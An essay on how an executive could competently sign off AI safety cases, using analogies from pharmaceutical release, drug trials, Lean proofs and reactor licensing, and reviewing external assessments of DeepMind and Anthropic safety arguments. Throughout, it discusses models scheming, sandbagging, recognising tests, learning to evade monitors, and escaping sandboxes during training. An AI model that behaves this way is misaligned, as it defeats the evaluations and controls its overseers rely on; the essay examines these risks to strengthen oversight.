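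In the European Union, a Qualified Person must certify each batch of medicine before the manufacturer can release it. Directive 2001/83/EC requires this person to have a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and normally at least two years of practical experience. The Qualified Person records in a register that the company made and checked the batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's permission to sell it.

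A Qualified Person can sign for a batch of medicine without certifying that the medicine works, even if nobody knows how it works. Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, but its American label still lists its mechanism in mania as unknown. A Qualified Person can sign for a batch of lithium tablets because the authorisation states how much lithium each tablet should contain, and a laboratory can measure it.

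EU guidance lets a Qualified Person rely on the company's quality system, on audits and on confirmations from other Qualified Persons instead of watching every step herself. This deference must be warranted, meaning she must have continuing assurance that her reliance is well founded.

An AI developer could quickly copy part of this job. Someone could usefully certify that the network on the company's servers is the one the testers examined, that the tests ran as planned, and that nobody left out unfavorable results. But the Qualified Person compares each batch with a specification that a regulator has already judged acceptable, and no such specification exists for a frontier model. A developer's equivalent could vouch that the model is the one that passed the tests and still not know whether the tests were good enough.

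### Why regulators approve drugs they can't explain

Someone had to judge lithium before there was a specification to judge it against. Regulators approve drugs on the basis of controlled trials, so a company that can't explain how its drug works can still get it approved if the trials show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

Knowing a mechanism can even mislead people. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to be associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them. Researchers then ran a large trial that randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Echt et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1991). An outsider who knew nothing about the heart but asked whether anyone had counted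 the deaths would have asked a better question than many cardiologists did.

This is good support for the proposal, but it sets a high standard. The trial worked because it enrolled the kind of patients who would take the drugs and measured the outcome that mattered. Most tests of frontier models measure something else, such as how often a model misbehaves in a staged task. That rate may be a poor proxy for what the model will do at a customer's chemical plant, just as irregular heartbeats are a poor proxy for death.

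### Certifying 17 million lines that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it.

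They could do this because Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel agrees that each step follows from the rules of logic. People have studied the kernel for years, and it is tiny compared with the proof. What people still have to check is that the theorem is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, and fits on one line:

If ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

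A mathematician has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem and defines ζ correctly, and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't. This takes expertise, but it doesn't require understanding the proof's 17 million lines.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proofs. Even if Claude had wanted to deceive everyone, it would have had to get a false step past Lean's kernel. No test of a frontier model's behaviour gives comparable assurance. A developer may be able to prove some narrow claims this way, for example that a particular sandbox program never opens a connection to an address outside a fixed list. But nobody can write "this model will not cause severe harm" in Lean, because nobody has an exact definition of severe harm, let alone of the hospitals and chemical plants where the model will work.

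In each case, what the certifiers don't know doesn't affect their evidence. The laboratory would detect if a tablet had too little lithium regardless of what lithium does in the brain, the deaths in the heart trial would have shown up no matter which theory of heartbeats was right, and the kernel would reject an invalid step no matter who wrote it. So the proposal is most plausible where the evidence would be different if the claim were false, regardless of how the thing works inside.

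### Choosing which expert to believe

The vice president will also have to rely on people who know more than she does. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. If you could rationally believe only what you had the evidence for yourself, none of the 99 could have rationally believed their own result. Hardwig concludes that a belief can be rational if you have good reasons to think someone else has good reasons for it.

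*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) argues that relying on an expert depends on the expert's honesty as well as their skill. This is circular if the expert is an AI agent, since the safety case may be meant to establish whether models like it are honest.

Suppose two experts disagree: the head of training says the sandbox will contain the model, and an outside evaluator says it won't. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use. She can listen to them argue and notice who answers the other's objections, although a quick talker may do this well and still be wrong. She can ask whose view other experts share, what experts think of their credentials, and what each stands to gain. She can also look at their track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence.

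Agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they reached their views independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Agreement among copies of one model that review each other's work is weak evidence for much the same reason.

His example of a track record is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson can't follow the calculation but can go outside on the day and look. The vice president could check small predictions the same way, by asking the head of training and the evaluator how many of the next 50 staged escape attempts will succeed and comparing their answers with the result. This doesn't work for predictions of catastrophe, because after one wrong prediction there might be no chance to make another.

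Outsiders have the same problem with evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then tell the competent and tough evaluators from the friendly ones. But this is hard to arrange. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up, which is a fair concern. But it leaves readers to judge the assessment by METR's credentials, interests and record.

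### Six outsiders and a DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, a team of outsiders published an assessment of a frontier safety case, which they had made without knowing how the developer built the model. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled person and an awareness of its own situation to do such harm. It had tested Gemini for both and concluded that the model lacked the capabilities it would need.

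*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. The reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had contact with DeepMind only to clarify the main claim at the start and to let the company comment on a draft.

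The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating its argument unusually clearly, but they found a good deal wrong with it. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the network alone or the network with tools and a memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

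The reviewers also attacked the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden anything, and the crash required only access to a privileged system and a failure of the ordinary checks. This is a strong objection, and the reviewers could make it without knowing anything about Gemini.

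Two reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked strong stealth abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. They found the exercise useful for thinking about the evidence but got little from the ratings themselves.

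They had no proof that Gemini hadn't been sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They couldn't say how much risk remained, and they didn't know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

The six reviewers could therefore say with some confidence that the argument wasn't good enough for a high-stakes decision, but not whether the model was safe. A signatory in their position would be competent to refuse approval long before she was competent to give it, because one faulty step is enough to reject an argument, but she has to be satisfied with every step to approve it.

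### METR on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a structured argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, which reached a view on whether the risk was acceptable, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

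METR's best guess was that the risk in July 2026 had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

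So METR thought the conclusion was probably right but much of the argument for it was poor. A signatory has to be able to judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it. If the vice president got such a review, she shouldn't sign the safety case just because she agreed with its conclusion. She could send it back and ask for one that relies on the model's limited abilities and expires when a more capable model arrives.

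METR had been just as blunt about an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, which argued that the risk of the company's models automating research was very low and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence didn't adequately support the claim. Anyone who has been taught to judge evidence could see the problem with relying on such a small survey of the company's own staff.

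### The objection that the evidence depends on the training

The most serious objection to the proposal is that you may need to know how a developer built a model in order to know which evidence about it to trust.

Suppose the vice president thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model would pass a certain safety test 95% of the time and a dangerous one only 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%:

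(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

But a dangerous model that recognised the test and behaved well would also pass 95% of the time. A pass would then leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, but the vice president can no longer assume that the 20% is right.

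To find out whether it is, she would want to know how the company trained the model. If the company had spent months rewarding the model for good behaviour in situations that looked like the test, a pass would be worth about as much as a good mark from a student who had seen the exam paper. Cotra makes the same complaint about alignment benchmarks in general, saying it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them.

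The structure of Anthropic's risk report supports the objection. Anthropic gives four claims to support its argument that its models have no severe hidden misalignment. Two of them concern training processes, so nobody could assess them without knowing something about training. The DeepMind reviewers also thought that testing the finished product alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment, and they wanted assurance about how the company had developed the product.

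### How far the replies go

The examiner in the comparison needs to know whether the student had seen the exam paper, but not how the student learned to read. Similarly, the vice president may need only a few facts about the training: whether it included anything like these tests, whether the model or a related model wrote the tests, and whether training penalised the model when a monitor caught it, which might have taught it to avoid the monitor. If the head of training knew these facts, he could provide them in an afternoon. But someone has to know which facts matter, and the list will grow as researchers discover new ways for a test to fail.

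The signatory can also ask whether the test picks out models that researchers made dangerous on purpose, as a laboratory checks a blood test on samples from people known to have the disease. Standard evaluations failed to pick out one such model, Hacker-Opus. A signatory who had asked for that result would have stopped trusting those evaluations, even without knowing how the model she had to approve was trained. Passing this check is less conclusive than failing it, because a model that became dangerous by accident may not resemble one made dangerous on purpose.

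Other evidence depends less on the model's cooperation. Disconnecting the computers from the internet limits what a model can do whether it is honest or not. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough. That argument also depends partly on something other than the models' cooperation, but a model that sandbags could undermine it, and it gets weaker with each new model. In a March review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also relied in part on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is little help in detecting a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something serious.

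Finally, she can rely on people who know about the training. Anthropic has started to give a METR team employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. For a pipeline built by people, this is probably the best reply. But a chain of trust like Hardwig's has to end with someone who has the evidence. For each number in the physics paper, some physicist knew where it came from. If AI agents chose the training tasks and nobody studied their choices, even an evaluator with complete access to the company will find nobody there who knows about those choices.

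Premise 2 is therefore too strong. As the DeepMind reviewers showed, people can find a safety case unsound without understanding how the developer built the model. They can also sometimes find part of a case sound, if its evidence would look the same however the model was built. But the premise is close to the truth when the whole case rests on the model behaving well in tests that it may recognise as tests. A signatory whose job is to judge evidence still faces this problem, but she should be able to tell when a case has it.

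### What such a signatory would need to be able to do

A developer that certified people for this job could require each of them to be able to:

- Say exactly what she is approving, including which model, with which tools, for which users and until when. If the safety case promises no "severe harm" without defining it, she sends it back.
- Explain, for each important test, what result a dangerous model would have produced and how the testers know.
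- Notice when a test measures a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and ask what connects the two.
- Recognise when several pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason, such as four reports that rely on one monitor.
- Do simple arithmetic with rates and samples, enough to know how little it proves that an engineer found no faults in 20 graders out of 400.
- Ask which facts about the training would make a result worthless, and get the answers from someone who has looked.
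- Choose between two experts who disagree, and write down why, with reference to what each stands to gain and how often each has been right.
- Separate a conclusion she believes from an argument that fails to support it.
- Identify the claims she isn't competent to judge, and find someone who is.
- Refuse, or approve something narrower, when the answer to a question that matters is that nobody knows.

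## Recording and testing what a signatory understands

A developer could certify the vice president in all these skills and still not know whether she understands the safety case she is signing. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a method for checking this. She would write down what she understands, what she takes on trust and what she doesn't understand, and other people would test her on it.

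### What the experts write and what the signatory writes

The experts who prepare the safety case also write an Understanding Basis, which argues that the company knows enough to make a particular decision. It starts from the safety case and adds checks based on Elgin's account of understanding and Bloomfield's earlier paper. The experts record where each piece of evidence came from and why anyone should trust it. They list the argument's simplifications and ask whether each is true enough for this decision. They compare the case with what people in other fields have found, and explain any surprises. They also ask whether the case is suspiciously neat, for instance because someone left out awkward facts or drew the system's boundary so that it excluded a problem.

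The person who has to decide writes a Personal Understanding Statement. Its top claim is: "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The statement is a small safety case about the decision-maker instead of the model, with its own evidence and defeaters. For a training run, the vice president would have to understand four things:

- The safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the run is safe.
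- The system in its context, which includes the sandbox, the monitors and the people who watch them as well as the model.
- The decision, including what the run is for and what follows if she is wrong to approve it.
- The choice of that decision. Why is she deciding whether to start this run, and not a smaller one?

Barrett and colleagues treat the last as a gate, because she could understand everything else perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

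She shows that she understands each of the four through five capabilities. Applied to the claim that the sandbox will hold, they would be:

- Reason: trace how the claim follows from the evidence.
- Explain: put the argument in her own words to someone who will question her.
- Predict: say which parts of the case weaken if an engineer opens one outside connection.
- Challenge: think of a way the claim could be false that the experts haven't listed.
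- Revise: say how the case would have to change if the claim were false, and whether anyone could feasibly make that change.

She doesn't need to do all this for every part of the case, but she has to label each part. She labels a part "direct grasp" if she can reconstruct and defend it herself. Otherwise she labels it "warranted deference", and she has to know what role it plays in the case and state her grounds for trusting the people who do understand it.

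### The register of what she doesn't grasp

The statement also contains a register of gaps, which records how well the signatory understands each one (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on understanding it.

A signatory can leave a gap in her understanding alone if her decision doesn't depend on it. Barrett and colleagues call such a gap "felicitous ignorance". Otherwise, she has to close the gap, defer to someone with stated grounds, or not decide. An executive can therefore understand enough to approve a run without understanding most of the training pipeline.

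The weakness is that answering the second question also takes understanding. A signatory who doesn't know that graders shape a model's behaviour will record that her decision doesn't depend on them. An expert who had no part in the run should probably fill in that column before she does.

The signatory also records any unease she can't explain, then looks for its cause. If the unease remains after the search, it counts as a defeater. The final verdict on her understanding is "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient".

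### Why the method slows people down

Barrett and colleagues add "designed friction", meaning tests that stop a decision-maker from accepting a well-written case without scrutiny. She might have to retell part of the formal argument as a plain story, defend the case without AI assistance, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written analysis. She might also go through the case claim by claim with a fixed list of prompt words such as "partial" and "assumed", a technique engineers use to look for hazards in chemical plants.

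The friction is a response to the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, the participants rated their understanding lower. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure and reports that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

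Expertise doesn't prevent the illusion. In research that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday ones. People also overrate their understanding of a subject when they think others around them understand it well, so an executive who works among machine learning researchers may overrate hers. Her seniority may matter less. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 people, in which power made participants more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

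Explaining something may not show people where their gaps are, though. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. In one experiment, people who only copied out a paragraph about a room also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as those who tried to explain something.

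So if the vice president feels less confident after explaining the sandbox, she may have become more modest without finding the flaw. That is a reason to give her tests with right answers, such as finding planted errors, and to give less weight to how well she thinks she understands. Testing her without AI assistance also looks sensible, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. But the participants in these experiments were explaining zips and helicopters, and nobody has repeated the experiments with executives and safety cases.

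### How reactor operators prove they understand a reactor

The United States has long examined the people who control its reactors. In the process described in NRC (1998), an applicant for an operator's licence takes written examinations on reactor theory and on the particular plant, then an operating test, partly with a crew on a simulator and partly alone on a walk through the plant. *Operating tests*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the applicant to "demonstrate an understanding of and the ability to perform" a sample from 13 kinds of task, one of which is recognising alarms and responding properly.

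The requalification rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires plant operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. The plant keeps each operator's answers on file until the licence comes up for renewal.

These examinations have two features that the Personal Understanding Statement lacks. Under the section *Implementation*, the regulator must approve any questions the plant writes. Under *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, an operator who fails the examination, held every two years, automatically comes off duty until she has retrained and passed.

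The examiners can also check whether an operator correctly predicted what happens when a pump fails, because they have a simulator that behaves like the plant. No simulator shows what a frontier model would learn if someone changed a grader in week three, so having an expert mark the vice president's prediction can only show whether she agrees with the expert.

A developer could test a signatory on some of its own past failures, where the right answer is already known. It could give the vice president the safety case for an earlier run that went wrong, hide the outcome, and ask which claim she trusts least. The developer would soon run out of past failures, and the next one may be of a new kind, but a signatory who missed the claim that failed in three earlier cases would be a worrying choice to sign another.

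### The trial at an invented robotics company

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and from Bloomfield. They played the experts and the decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people in places like car factories. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write code. RobotCorp's safety case had to show that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, over three months, of causing a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million.

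The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's own safety case for Gemini 2.5, the one that outsiders had reviewed, but couldn't because it covered only use inside Google, under Google's oversight. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. The threshold for severe harm, as the reviewers had interpreted it, was also 100 times higher than RobotCorp's.

So the team restricted the agent to the group that writes the robots' code and designed physical limits that no software could override. They stopped assuming that a human reviewer could outwit the agent and proposed automated checks that it couldn't alter. When they compared their case with British government guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed dangers they had missed, such as the agent influencing staff or helping an outsider get into the company's systems.

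By then they had a list of controls but no evidence that any of them worked, so they changed what the head of product development would decide. Instead of whether to deploy the agent, the choice was now only whether to keep funding the controls and the evidence. The decision about deployment would be made at a later review.

Barrett and colleagues report as their main finding that checking whether people understood enough led to changes in the system, the argument and the decision. The changes look like improvements, but the trial had no comparison group, and competent reviewers using a conventional process might also have told RobotCorp not to deploy without evidence.

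Each of the four participants then drafted a Personal Understanding Statement for one of the four things to be understood. Between them they designed 33 tests. In one, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes and takes 15 minutes of questions. In another, an expert prepares six changes in secret, and the decision-maker has to predict the effects of at least five, either correctly or with good reasoning.

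Nobody took the tests, so the trial can't show whether they distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who don't, or whether a busy executive would put up with them.

Writing the drafts still made the participants admit to gaps in a case they had helped to build. One wrote that they didn't understand at all how anyone had arrived at the figure of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on it. Another distrusted how complete the argument looked, and wrote that a well-built argument can make you feel you understand it before you do.

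### A statement for a frontier training run

Here is what the vice president might write before a six-week run in which an AI system will choose the practice tasks and change the mix every hour. The details are invented.

- Claim: My understanding is sufficient to approve this run, on the basis of the Understanding Basis I received on Monday.
- Safety justification: I can explain the argument without notes. It needs the sandbox to hold, and it needs training not to teach the model to get around safeguards. I found two of three planted errors. I missed that two claims relied on the same monitor.
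- System in its context: I can say who watches the run at night and how they stop it. I defer to the head of security on the sandbox.
- Decision: If I am wrong, the model could escape during training or take a dangerous habit into our products. Waiting would cost us about a month.
- Choice of decision: The training team proposed the full run. Nobody has shown me what we would learn from a smaller one.

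| What I don't fully grasp | How much I grasp | Does my decision depend on it? | What I will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software divides the calculations among the chips | Its role only | No | Nothing |
| Whether the sandbox would contain the model | Its role only | Yes | Defer to the head of security, who took me through two weeks of attacks by outside testers and told me what they hadn't tried |
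| Whether the changing mix of tasks will teach the model to get around safeguards | Not at all | Yes | I can't close this gap or defer to anyone. The head of training doesn't know, and nobody has a method for finding out |

Her verdict has to be "insufficient" because the third entry is a claim that the whole argument needs and nobody can support. She therefore can't make the claim in the first line. "Sufficient subject to reservations" would suit a gap she could work around, such as an attack the testers hadn't tried but could try next week.

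She could change the decision, as the RobotCorp team did. For example, she could approve two small training runs, one with a fixed list of tasks and one with an hourly mix, and have engineers compare how the models behave around safeguards. She understands enough to approve that, as long as the small models are too weak to do much harm. But the result might not carry over to a full-sized model, in which case the third entry would still be there when she was asked again to approve the six-week run.

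### One more document

An AI system that can draft a safety case overnight can also write the vice president's statement of what she understands, including admissions of doubt, and she would sign that too. Bloomfield hopes that recording understanding will reduce the risk that automation "merely industrializes persuasive paperwork", but the record could easily become more of that paperwork.

Barrett and colleagues reply that the statement should drive people's understanding throughout the work, rather than be a form they sign at the end. They also see the tests as a defence against documents that an AI has shaped to win acceptance. This is a good reply, because even if an AI wrote the statement that a signatory understands the sandbox, she must find the planted errors herself when she takes the test without the AI's help.

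But a company in a hurry will be inclined to keep the statement and drop the tests, because the tests take longer. A real decision-maker would have to cover all four subjects, and even if she could skip half of the 33 tests, she would spend days on the rest before each run. There was a hint of this problem in the trial, where the participant who wrote about the choice of decision, the part meant to act as a gate, entered "None identified" in the register of gaps.

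It would be safer to shorten the statement than to skip the test. The developer could pick the three or four claims on which the decision depends most, test the vice president on those, and record her results in a one-page statement. A test result such as "Found one planted error out of three" is harder to write for show than an assurance such as "I have a good understanding of the monitoring arrangements".

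### Deference with nobody at the end of it

The vice president may defer to the head of security, who defers to an engineer, who defers to the AI agent that wrote the sandbox's code. Each person can honestly report that the next in the chain understands the code. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar chain, from a chief executive through a chief technology officer and a head of research to safety engineers, but leave open how a chief executive could show that such a chain is justified.

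Long chains of trust are fragile even when the person at the end knows the answer. In a chain of four people, the first three have to be right about whom to trust and the last has to be right about the sandbox. If each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. The chief executive, who checks only the first link, may think it is 90%.

The method helps a little, because it shows each time someone defers to another person's judgment and requires grounds for doing so. In one of the 33 tests, the decision-maker has to say what she would do if she learned that the technical team hadn't understood a risk she accepted on their word, though unfortunately she marks that test herself.

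The RobotCorp team also wanted a check for harmful behaviour that an agent had spread across several harmless-looking code changes. They noted that RobotCorp had no established practice to defer to, because there was no standard precedent for such a check.

A stricter rule would solve most of this. The register could accept "defer" only if it names the person at the end of the chain, and that person claims direct grasp and has passed a test on it. The vice president could probably find such a person for the sandbox, or pay someone to become one. She would find nobody for the mix of tasks, and she would learn this before signing. The rule can't supply the missing knowledge, but it would keep three people's trust in one another from being mistaken for it.

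### When the verdict is "insufficient"

Suppose the decision-maker writes "insufficient" and the chief executive starts the run anyway. Under the method, she can send the Understanding Basis back for more work, defer the decision with reasons, or withhold it. She leaves a record that an outsider can inspect, but Barrett and colleagues don't say who would make the company wait.

A signatory can also easily write "sufficient" when the gaps listed in the register suggest otherwise. One RobotCorp participant claimed to understand the safety justification well enough to continue investing, but listed three gaps on which the decision depended. About one of them, the participant wrote, "I cannot argue this away." The method's rules didn't allow that claim until someone had closed the gaps or justified deferring on them. This was only a draft for an imaginary company, but an executive with a launch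 date would feel much more pressure to do the same. Unless the law protects recorded doubts, she would also have a personal reason to write "partially" when she means "not at all".

The developer could copy the rule for reactor operators and automatically block a run while the register contained an open gap that the decision depended on. The run could start only if a named superior took over the risk in writing, as a British officer must when refusing a duty holder the money for a repair. The chief executive could still overrule the signatory, but only by putting his own name next to the third entry.

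Shrinking the decision also has a risk. The participant who found no gaps in the choice of decision still worried that RobotCorp might face a long and possibly endless series of similar reviews, each approving a bit more spending without settling whether the agent was safe. By the fifth review, the company might have spent so much that refusing to deploy was no longer realistic. If the vice president approves her two small runs, she should write down beforehand what result would make her refuse the large one.
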